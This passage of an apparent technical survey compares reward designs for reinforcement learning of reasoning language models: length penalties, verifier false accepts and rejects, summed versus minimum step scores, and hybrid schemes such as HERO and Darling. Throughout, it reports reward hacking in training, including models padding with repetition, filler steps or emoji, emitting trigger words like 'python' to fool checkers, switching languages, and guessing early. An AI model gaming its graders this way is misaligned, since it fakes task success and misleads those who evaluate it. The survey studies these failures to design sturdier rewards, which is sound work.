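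Responses can also grow longer without a reward for length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a reward for correctness only. Responses grew until they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell because many responses never finished.

### The main designs

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compare each response with the others for the same prompt. For a response of length L, they calculate

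λ = 0.5 − (L − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the extreme lengths in the group. A correct response gets λ, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response gets λ only when λ is negative, so a wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short. The scale is relative, so a gap of 10 tokens between the extremes has the same effect as a gap of 10,000.

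In preliminary experiments, this penalty slowed the early phase of training. The team therefore trained without it first, then added it at a constant weight. Their update subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a length penalty with a small weight has a small effect even when every answer is correct.

Yeo and colleagues wanted to steady the growth in length, and to make the model think for longer when it was likely to be wrong. Their cosine reward is

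R = r_M + ½(r₀ − r_M)(1 + cos(πL/M))

where M is the maximum length, r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_M the reward at the maximum. Right and wrong answers have separate values of r₀ and r_M. In one setting, the reward for a right answer falls from 6 to 5 as the response gets longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the maximum gets a separate penalty. Compared with the reward for correctness only, the cosine reward kept length and training accuracy much steadier and improved test results.

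*DAPO* penalises only responses that come close to the limit. A penalty for every unfinished response can punish sound reasoning just for being long, so the method offers two alternatives. One leaves unfinished responses out of the update. The other raises the penalty gradually, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

penalty = λ × max(0, (L − S) / (M − S))

where S is a safe length and λ is now a fixed coefficient. With S = 3,000 and M = 4,000, a response of 2,900 tokens loses nothing and one of 3,500 tokens loses λ/2. The gradual version doesn't always help. In a test of the full method on a number puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found neither alternative effective. The gradual penalty produced the shortest responses, which the paper blames for limiting exploration.

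In *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) compare length only among correct responses. A correct response earns exp(−0.05z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average for correct responses in its group. A response one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.95, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 1.05. A wrong response earns −1, so in a group of eight every correct response earns far more than any wrong one.

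Other designs also take difficulty into account. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty for a correct response by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem. With γ = 1, a correct response to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the penalty. Responses that reach the limit unfinished always get the full penalty, since a model could otherwise use up its whole budget with little penalty.

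### A hard problem under four rewards

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard problem. Two are correct and use 50% and 90% of the maximum length. Two are serious but failed attempts that use 90%, and four are quick wrong guesses that use 10%. The table gives the GRPO advantages for a correctness reward of 1 and four treatments of length. Each penalty equals the share of the maximum length that the response uses, except in the last column, where it is the difference from the average length of the correct answers.

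| Response | No penalty | Penalty on all answers | Penalty on correct answers | Correct answers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50% | +1.73 | +1.57 | +2.59 | +2.14 |
| Correct, 90% | +1.73 | +0.67 | +0.15 | +1.24 |
| Failed attempt, 90% | −0.58 | −1.57 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| Quick wrong guess, 10% | −0.58 | +0.22 | −0.46 | −0.56 |

When the penalty applies to all answers, GRPO reinforces the quick guesses even though they are all wrong. Applying it only to correct answers stops this but almost erases the credit for the longer solution. The wrong answers have a length penalty of zero, which pulls the group's average penalty towards zero and makes both correct answers look long. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this the dilution of the length baseline and gives it as one reason why length penalties often lower accuracy. Zhang and Zuo largely avoid it by comparing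 correct answers only with each other.

A length penalty on all answers can make guessing earn more on average than attempting the problem. Suppose an attempt uses 90% of the maximum length and a guess uses 10%. With a penalty of this size, the attempt earns more only if it raises the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. Multiplying the penalty by 0.1 lowers that threshold to 8 points, but guessing still earns more on a problem where an attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a guess never does. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the attempt earns more in that case at either strength.

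The result changes again if a guess is sometimes right. With the penalty at full strength, a correct attempt earns 0.1 and a correct guess 0.9, so the attempt must be nine times as likely to succeed to match the guess's expected reward. At a tenth of the strength, it need only be about 9% more likely, in relative terms. Restricting the penalty to correct answers preserves the incentive to attempt problems that the model can't guess, but the coefficient still matters for those it can.

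### Padding to collect a reward

Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, their model exploited the cosine reward by repeating itself to lengthen its responses to hard questions instead of solving them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which they take as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

Their formula explains why this happened on hard questions. In the setting described above, lengthening a response lowers the reward for a right answer by up to 1 point but raises it for a wrong answer by up to 10. If the extra text doesn't change the chance of being right, padding raises the average reward whenever that chance is below 10/11 (about 91%). The incentive grows as accuracy falls, and Yeo and colleagues did find more repetition when training accuracy was low.

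They added a penalty for repeated sequences of tokens, which shortened the responses and improved test results. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves. They trained with a version of PPO that gave the correctness reward and the repetition penalty separate discount factors per token. The model started at 50.4% on MATH-500. It reached 55.7% with no discount on either reward, and 58.0% with a factor of 0.999 on the repetition penalty. With a factor of 0.99 on both, it fell to 47.9%. At that rate, a reward 1,000 tokens away has almost no influence on the current token, and the model abandoned approaches that didn't quickly lead to a reward.

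In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler reward for long answers had a similar effect. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, rewarding each response for correctness plus the fraction of the maximum length it used. Responses soon approached the limit of 6,144 tokens. The share that reached a readable answer fell to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest, while accuracy among the finished answers hardly changed. Phrases associated with unproductive repetition also became more common. The extra tokens evidently helped little, though the phrase count relies on a list of keywords that can also appear in useful checking.

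### Short answers and giving up

He and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, subtracting each answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, from its reward. The smallest model's responses shortened gradually, then collapsed after about step 35, and the accuracy of its finished answers dropped substantially. The largest model stayed fairly stable.

The 4-billion-parameter model's responses shortened at first and then grew again, mainly because wrong answers stayed long while right ones kept shrinking. Fewer responses reached an answer. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. GRPO's division by response length may have contributed, because for the same advantage it penalizes each token of a failed 6,000-token response a tenth as much as each token of a failed 600-token response. Their runs don't test either explanation.

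The survey by Wang and colleagues describes GRPO-λ, a method whose developers found that length penalties tend to make accuracy collapse abruptly, often early in training. GRPO-λ applies the penalty only to the groups with the highest share of correct answers. *Kimi k1.5* delays its length penalty for similar reasons, but the delay depends on the stage of training rather than on a measure of whether the model can solve each problem.

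*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalises long wrong answers to encourage a model to give up on problems beyond its ability instead of wasting tokens on them. This makes sense for a finished model but is riskier during training, because the model may still learn to solve problems that it currently fails.

Zhang and Zuo noticed that a model under a token limit gains by guessing before it runs out of space, which is a subtler form of giving up. Its average accuracy can then rise while the share of problems it solves on every attempt falls. They introduced the reward of −1 for wrong answers to discourage such guessing. The table gives their results on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

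| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 6,990 | 29.2% | 7,113 |
| Length reward | 43.8% | 5,275 | 30.8% | 5,210 |
| Plus extra weight on hard problems | 45.8% | 5,323 | 32.5% | 5,437 |
| Plus −1 for wrong answers | 47.0% | 6,104 | 34.5% | 6,308 |

They explain the last row by saying that answering is now worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% sure. However, the model can't decline to answer and score zero, and GRPO gives the same advantages for rewards of 1 and −1 as for 1 and 0. The change does double the gap between right and wrong answers, which roughly halves the relative influence of length in groups that contain both. A weaker length reward would explain why the responses became longer again. The table has no row for GRPO without a length reward, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on correctness.

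### When every answer is correct

As shown earlier, the coefficient of a length penalty cancels under GRPO when every answer in a group is correct. Chang and colleagues responded with two changes, which they call Anchor-based Process Reward (APR).

First, they penalise only the text after the final answer first appears. A correct response receives a reward of 1 − βT, where T is the number of reasoning tokens after that point, and a wrong one receives 0. With β = 0.0002, a correct response with 1,000 such tokens receives 0.8. The length of the derivation before that point does not affect the reward. Second, they train with DAPO, which filters out groups in which every response is correct.

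The filter restores the coefficient's effect but also discards the groups in which shortening is probably safest. Even so, APR cut average length by 53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 57% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, 14% of the reasoning came after the answer, compared with 20 to 28% in the competing models.

Chang and colleagues also compared the two algorithms on the smaller model. GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached in 50, and 600 steps to match its reduction in length. They attribute the faster start to DAPO's gradual penalty near the limit. Since DAPO changes several things at once, the comparison can't show how much the filter helped.

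He and colleagues reach a similar result without discarding anything. Their method, CARE, splits each group of answers into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy. It rewards brevity if the shorter half did better, rewards length if the longer half did, and ignores length if they tied. The halves always tie when the answers are all right or all wrong, so length has no effect in the groups where its coefficient would otherwise cancel.

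### Accuracy lost per token saved

The largest set of comparable figures comes from *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), by the Nvidia group that later developed GDPO. The paper tests several models derived from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with a generous limit of 32,000 tokens. Among them, Laser-DE uses a length reward that depends on difficulty, AdaptThink learns to skip its reasoning on simple problems, and LC-R1 combines a reward for conciseness with one for removing unhelpful text. DLER's own training gives zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens, and its difficulty-aware version lowers this limit to 2,000 for problems the model usually solves.

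| Model | MATH, change in accuracy | MATH, change in tokens | AIME 2024, change in accuracy | AIME 2024, change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-R1 | −3.0 points | −62% | −5.2 points | −45% |
| AdaptThink | −2.2 | −50% | −2.3 | −23% |
| Laser-DE | −0.1 | −56% | −0.2 | −57% |
| DLER | +0.6 | −59% | +0.2 | −76% |
| DLER, difficulty-aware | +0.6 | −63% | −1.5 | −78% |

LC-R1 lost more accuracy on AIME, the harder test, but responses there are also much longer. Per 1,000 tokens saved, LC-R1 lost 1.2 points on MATH and 0.9 on AIME, while AdaptThink lost 1.1 and 0.8. The better methods lost almost nothing on either test, so the loss in accuracy depends more on the training method than on the number of tokens saved. The released models also differ in their training data, and AIME is a small test, so differences of a point or two there mean little.

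Liu and colleagues' recipe reduced accuracy more when the starting model was stronger. On an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it cut average length by 55%, but accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME and from 95.4% to 95.0% on MATH. They attribute this to the public training problems, which may be too easy for this model. Applying only the largest quarter of the weight changes to the original model, scaled by 0.7, restored AIME accuracy to 66.7% and still reduced token use by 46%.

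Whole tests are a crude measure of difficulty, because each contains some problems that a given model always solves and others that it never solves. He and colleagues sorted problems by how often the untrained model solved them. Among problems it solved more than 75% or at most 25% of the time, accuracy barely depended on length. Among the rest, accuracy was highest when answers were about as long as the average correct answer, or slightly shorter, and lower when they were much shorter or longer than that. After training with the penalty on all answers, the model was also more accurate on many of these remaining problems. But that gain is measured against the untrained model, so the correctness reward may account for some or all of it.

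*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found the same rise and fall across three models and two kinds of task. With longer responses, the model's most common answer was right more often, but its individual answers varied more. A user who takes a majority vote over many responses may therefore want longer ones than a user who reads a single response. The best penalty strength also varied with the method and the model, so a coefficient from one paper may not suit another model.

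Token limits during testing can make training for shorter responses look much better than it is. Chang and colleagues tested with a limit of 8,192 tokens. At that limit, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% on AIME 2024 and the DLER model scored 51.3%. With the 32,000-token limit, the scores were 55.4% and 55.6%. Most of the apparent gain at the lower limit comes from finishing within the limit. Of the smaller model's unfinished responses, 23% already contained the right answer.

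### Penalties and simple cut-offs

A cut-off is a crude length penalty, since an unfinished response receives no reward. It doesn't distinguish a finished response of 400 tokens from one of 3,900. Earlier attempts to train with a strict cut-off often reduced accuracy, and Liu and colleagues set out to show that the optimiser caused this.

At the start of their training, nearly half the prompts had no successful response among 16, mostly because all 16 ran past 4,000 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, AIME accuracy kept falling as responses got shorter. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's, raised accuracy by about 3 points at the same length. They then loosened the upper clipping limit, which had been restricting increases in the probability of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and discarded groups in which every response got the same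 reward. Together, these changes recovered the lost accuracy.

Next, they kept the rest of this recipe fixed and replaced the cut-off with more elaborate penalties, including a cosine penalty and Laser's. Each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than the cut-off at both. Training with the cut-off also took less compute, because generation could stop at 4,000 tokens. This is the most direct comparison available, although it covers only one model and only mathematics.

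Chang and colleagues' own evaluation agrees with it. These are averages over five mathematics tests, with the 8,192-token limit:

| Model | Original | APR | DLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, accuracy | 44.7% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| 1.5B, tokens | 5,195 | 2,449 | 2,508 |
| 7B, accuracy | 55.2% | 61.6% | 64.6% |
| 7B, tokens | 4,931 | 2,137 | 2,196 |

DLER's model, trained with a plain cut-off, was about 3 points more accurate at nearly the same length. It also had more training, with eight times as many responses per step, so the gap may not come from the reward.

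The experiments with CARE partly support the opposite conclusion. He et al. trained every method with a limit of 6,144 tokens and tested with a limit of 16,384. Their GRPO baseline had no length reward, so its only control on length was the cut-off at the token limit. ALP and DAST are earlier methods that adjust a length penalty to the problem's difficulty. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with average tokens in brackets.

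| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% (11,586) | 52.7% (11,078) | 52.9% (11,200) |
| GRPO with cut-off only | 41.2% (9,049) | 54.8% (7,767) | 58.6% (8,371) |
| ALP | 42.3% (9,862) | 54.9% (7,389) | 58.8% (8,292) |
| DAST | 38.6% (11,938) | 44.1% (11,811) | 57.0% (9,350) |
| CARE | 43.8% (8,154) | 57.4% (6,907) | 59.6% (7,707) |

The cut-off alone achieved about three-quarters or more of CARE's reduction in length. ALP performed about as well as the cut-off, and DAST did worse on every model. CARE was 1.0 to 2.6 points more accurate than the cut-off and used 8 to 11% fewer tokens, so a length reward can help if it adapts to what currently works for each problem. However, the cut-off baseline used ordinary GRPO, without the changes that made the cut-off work well in DLER. Neither group's results show that a fixed length penalty is clearly better than a well-trained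 cut-off.

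## Experiments that add learned or step-by-step rewards

A rule can check correctness only where there is something to check against, such as a known answer or a test suite, so it can't grade a wedding speech. Verma recommends using a rule where possible, because it gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute and makes clear what the model is being trained to do. But it gives little information, often a single 0 or 1 for thousands of tokens. A trained scorer can grade any response on a continuous scale and can also grade each step. Its score is an approximation, though, and a model in training may find responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

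In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error using 750 responses from three models to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| More flexible rule | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
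| AceMath reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

At the low threshold, the reward model accepts more correct answers than any other method, but it also accepts nearly half of the wrong ones. At the high threshold, it accepts fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the flexible rule does.

### False accepts and false rejects

*Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, confirms that rules for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, and finds that unit tests and language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, one rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as the AceMath model, which in another study accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Which error is more common can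 therefore vary even for the same scorer, depending on the threshold and the data.

These errors change the balance of a mixed reward. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, a right answer earns on average

J = 1 − a − b

more than a wrong one. J is 0.90 for the rule above and 0.50 for the language model. A format reward keeps its full size, so a format weight of 0.1 is worth 11% of a correct answer with the rule and 20% with the language model. On average, a right but badly formatted answer beats a wrong but well-formatted one only if w is below J, instead of below 1.

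False accepts matter most on hard prompts, and false rejects matter most on easy ones. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, there is a 34% chance that it accepts at least one in a group of eight wrong answers. If it rejects 14% of right answers, there is a 70% chance that it rejects at least one in a group of eight right answers. When exactly one answer is misjudged, it gets an advantage of +2.65 if it was accepted and −2.65 if it was rejected. A perfect verifier would give all eight answers in either group the same score, so correctness would have no influence.

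If a checker's errors are random, their effects on training largely average out. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* describes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. When a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept. Models also adapt to systematic rejections. When a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

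Huang and colleagues recommend checking answers with a rule wherever the rule is both precise and complete. Elsewhere, they suggest adding a model as a second check, as in their earlier experiment. They also prefer verifiers that classify answers to ones that write out a judgement, because the classifiers were much harder to fool, both on fixed answers and during training.

### Why adding up step scores pays for more steps

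The usual argument for scoring steps as well as final answers is that a final-answer checker can reward a correct answer reached through faulty logic, as *G3PO* (2026) notes. Step scores can also distinguish between responses with equal outcome rewards, according to *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026).

The simplest method is to add the step scores to the outcome reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, did this with a weight of 1 on each step score and 5 on a correct answer. Suppose a response to the notebook problem takes three good steps, each scored 0.95, and reaches the correct answer, 22. It earns 2.85 + 5 = 7.85. Another response takes the same three steps, adds thirty meaningless ones scored 0.2 each, and never answers, but it earns 2.85 +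 6 = 8.85. The scorer correctly gave the filler steps low scores, but those scores were still positive, so each one increased the total.

Their model exploited this loophole. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. The late steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the whole response scored 146.42. In tests on artificially padded solutions, neither a fixed penalty per step nor dividing by length reliably removed the incentive to pad.

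### Capping, taking differences and taking the worst step

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first caps each step reward at zero. If p is the step's score and η is a threshold, the step earns

min(p − η, 0)

so good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose points. The second pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns nothing beyond the outcome reward. The intermediate scores cancel, and the step rewards add up to the score of the first step alone. This is close to the potential-based rewards described earlier, except that the model can still gain up to 1 point with an opening that the scorer likes.

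Later work uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. The table applies each formula to the two responses above, with η = 0.9.

| Step reward | Three good steps and the right answer | The same steps, thirty fillers and no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.85 | 8.85 |
| Capped | 5.00 | −21.00 |
| Differences | 5.95 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 5.95 | 0.20 |

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and tested it on MATH, where it had started at 24.9%.

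| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 30.6% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Plus capped step scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differences | 30.7% |
| Plus both repairs | 31.4% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, but the best version was only 0.9 points more accurate than a model trained on correctness alone. Standardising the step scores only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and fell to 12.4% after five. Adding a learned score for the whole response made no difference, probably because the true answer was already available.

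Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, developed the version based on the lowest score, called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. Suppose a response starts with three steps of general planning, scored +0.9 each, and then makes two wrong calculations, scored −0.8 and −0.6. Before subtracting a baseline, the returns are:

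| Step | Sum of this and later scores | Worst-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Planning 2 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Planning 3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Wrong calculation 1 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Wrong calculation 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step scores encourages the opening and discourages attempts to calculate, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues observed this, and their training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when they added a correctness reward. When they used the worst step's score instead, training stayed stable for at least 200 steps and reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps that a correctness reward needed.

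With step scores as the only reward, the model still eventually learned to exploit them, at around training step 270 in one run. It wrote replies such as "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Giving the model known answers for 10% of the problems prevented this. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

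| Starting model | Before training | Correctness only | Step scores only | Step scores plus 10% known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The 5-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a small test on which the combined version scored 82.5% and correctness alone scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, the combined version averages 46.0% and correctness alone averages 45.3%. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it appears on four of the five tests. All the scores come from the best saved checkpoint.

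When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the verifier marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Other designs limit the reward for extra steps. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues) combines format, accuracy and step scores in the ratio 1:4:3. It divides a weighted average of the step scores by a number that grows slowly with the number of steps, so three perfect steps earn 0.57 and thirty earn 0.29. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) merges consecutive correct steps into one unit and rewards it once, so repeating a good step earns nothing more. After training on 1,070 problems, its 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points on AIME 2024, which is only about two of the test's 30 problems.

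### More recent results for step scores

Experiments from 2026 confirm that step scores are unsafe as the only reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different step scorers. With the first, which was trained on human labels, the model collapsed into nearly empty responses around iteration 30. With the second, which was trained without human labels, the model began exploiting the scorer much later. The third was trained in the usual way, using labels from the second. It stopped the empty responses, but the model then put its entire solution into one long step.

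A scorer that looks robust on fixed responses can still fail in training. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on step scores alone. According to *Checking the Checkers*, 43% of the increase in reward disappeared when the responses were rephrased, which means much of the increase came from style. One of the scorers had resisted direct attempts to find inputs that fool it, but the model still learned to exploit it during training.

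*VeriGate* (2026) uses step scores only when every response in a group fails the verifier, so a high step score can never outweigh a right answer in the same group, and hard prompts still provide a training signal. This is nearly the opposite of He and colleagues' rule, which scales the step reward for correct solutions by the group's accuracy. They want the model to explore while a problem is hard and refine its reasoning later. VeriGate's method is riskier when the scorer has a consistent bias, because step scores alone determine the update from a group of failures.

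Step rewards can also make an agent less likely to finish its task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent edited videos over many turns, and a judge scored each turn. When these scores had a fixed weight, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent ran out of turns in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when training used only the outcome. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three kinds of task, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. On a fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

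Sometimes step rewards don't help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested several ways of dividing responses into steps, assigning the rewards and scoring the steps, including rules and language-model judges. None gave a useful signal on either of two datasets with any of three model sizes. The rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra were very different from those for logic.

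### Learned scores inside the verifier's limits

Tao and colleagues designed HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) so that a learned score can rank responses without overruling the verifier. A rule first divides the group into accepted and rejected answers. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately in each part. Let x be 0 for the lowest score in a part and 1 for the highest. The rewards are

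rejected: −α + 2αx

accepted: 1 − β + 2βx

When α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. If four of eight answers are accepted and the rewards are evenly spaced within each range, GRPO gives the accepted answers advantages between +0.90 and +1.10.

The limits preserve the order within a group, but not the size of the update. If the rule rejects all eight answers and their scores are evenly spaced, the best one gets an advantage of +1.53 under ordinary GRPO, more than any right answer in the mixed group. Changing α has no effect here because it cancels, as the format weight did in group A. The rescaling also always puts the highest and lowest answers 2α apart, even if the reward model gave them nearly equal scores.

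Tao and colleagues first taught Qwen3-4B-Base with worked examples, then trained it on 2,000 problems of each kind. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with answers that are easy to check, then on two with answers that are hard to check, which GPT-4o graded. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the first group and 47.1% on the second.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
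|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4%, 54.6% | 58.3%, 57.1% | 62.0%, 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1%, 53.7% | 47.4%, 54.2% | 56.8%, 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1%, 54.0% | 56.1%, 58.9% | 58.8%, 64.1% |

The rule alone worked better than the reward model alone when the model was trained on easy-to-check problems. Training on hard-to-check problems with the rule left the model slightly worse on the easy-to-check tests than before training, while the reward model still helped. HERO had the highest average in every case, and also with a second, weaker model.

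Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones. This fits the rule's tendency to reject correct answers, which a good reward model can rank above the wrong ones. The narrowest range, 0.05, worked best when the training problems were easy to check, while wider ranges of 0.1 or 0.2 worked better for the mixture. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference.

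HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel this factor, so the factor can have an effect only if training omits that step. Tao and colleagues report that the factor raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on one of the hard tests. The second gain is about ten problems out of 250, so it could be due to chance.

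### Noise enlarged by normalisation

A learned score contains some noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write it as r = f + ε, where f is the response's true quality and ε is noise with variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then approximately

σ² = Var(f) + τ²

and noise makes up a share τ²/σ² of it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, noise accounts for 1% of the variance. If the responses are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for 86%. Dividing by σ gives both groups advantages of the same overall size. Without the division, the advantages in the second group are about a ninth as large as in the first. They are just as noisy, but they influence training less.

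Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 everyday prompts, with a reward model scoring quality. Some runs multiplied the quality reward by a diversity reward, based either on distinct four-word phrases or on a classifier that detects differences in meaning. Their method, Darling, uses the classifier and omits the division. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to a reference, first with the division and then without it.

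| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% |
| Quality × different phrases | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% |
| Quality × different meanings | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons, and the loss in the sixth is well within the uncertainty of about 4 points. With right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, removing the division made little difference, as the formula predicts for a reward without noise.

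Li and colleagues multiplied the two rewards to avoid having to match their scales. Standardising the rewards and adding them worked about as well, scoring 53.2% on AlpacaEval and 69.2% on Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems, multiplying the rewards also means that a wrong answer earns nothing for being different. Darling raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on these problems from 23.4% to 26.9%. The phrase-based reward lowered it to 22.5%, because the model learned to switch languages or comment on the problem's difficulty to make its text look different.

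### Training on checkable and open-ended tasks together

A trainer can also use a rule on some prompts and a learned scorer on others. In the Tencent paper *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 304,000 mathematics and science problems and 36,000 everyday prompts. Models trained only on the everyday prompts rarely learned to reason step by step, and the researchers hoped the habit would carry over from the checkable mathematics and science problems.

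A right answer to a checkable problem gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. For open-ended prompts, a reward model gives a score from −5 to 5. Correct formatting adds 0.5 for both kinds of prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt's responses, which removes the difference in scale between prompts, but the relative weight of the format reward still varies. The 0.5 is a quarter of the gap between right and wrong answers on a checkable problem, but more than twice the gap between two open-ended responses that score 3.0 and 3.2.

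The reward model gave long answers higher scores, so the answers grew while the reasoning before them did not. The team added a penalty that starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum when the difference is 2,048. A second penalty applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens. Together they can subtract up to 4 points. The model could still avoid the first penalty by padding its reasoning, so the penalty doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

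The team reports that the penalty made training more stable and that both the mixture and the penalty improved results. Their models also beat a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, but this is weak evidence about the mixture because the starting models were different.

### Scoring with a rubric

For open-ended tasks, many developers now give a language-model judge a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the usual formula:

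R = Σ_k w_k s_k / Σ_k w_k

where s_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give 3 points for naming the common side effects, 2 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for plain language. A response that meets the first two criteria earns 5/6, or 0.83. The reward can't exceed 1, so endless padding doesn't pay as it does with summed step scores. But a response that meets all three criteria and also recommends a dangerous dose still earns 1, because no criterion covers the dose.

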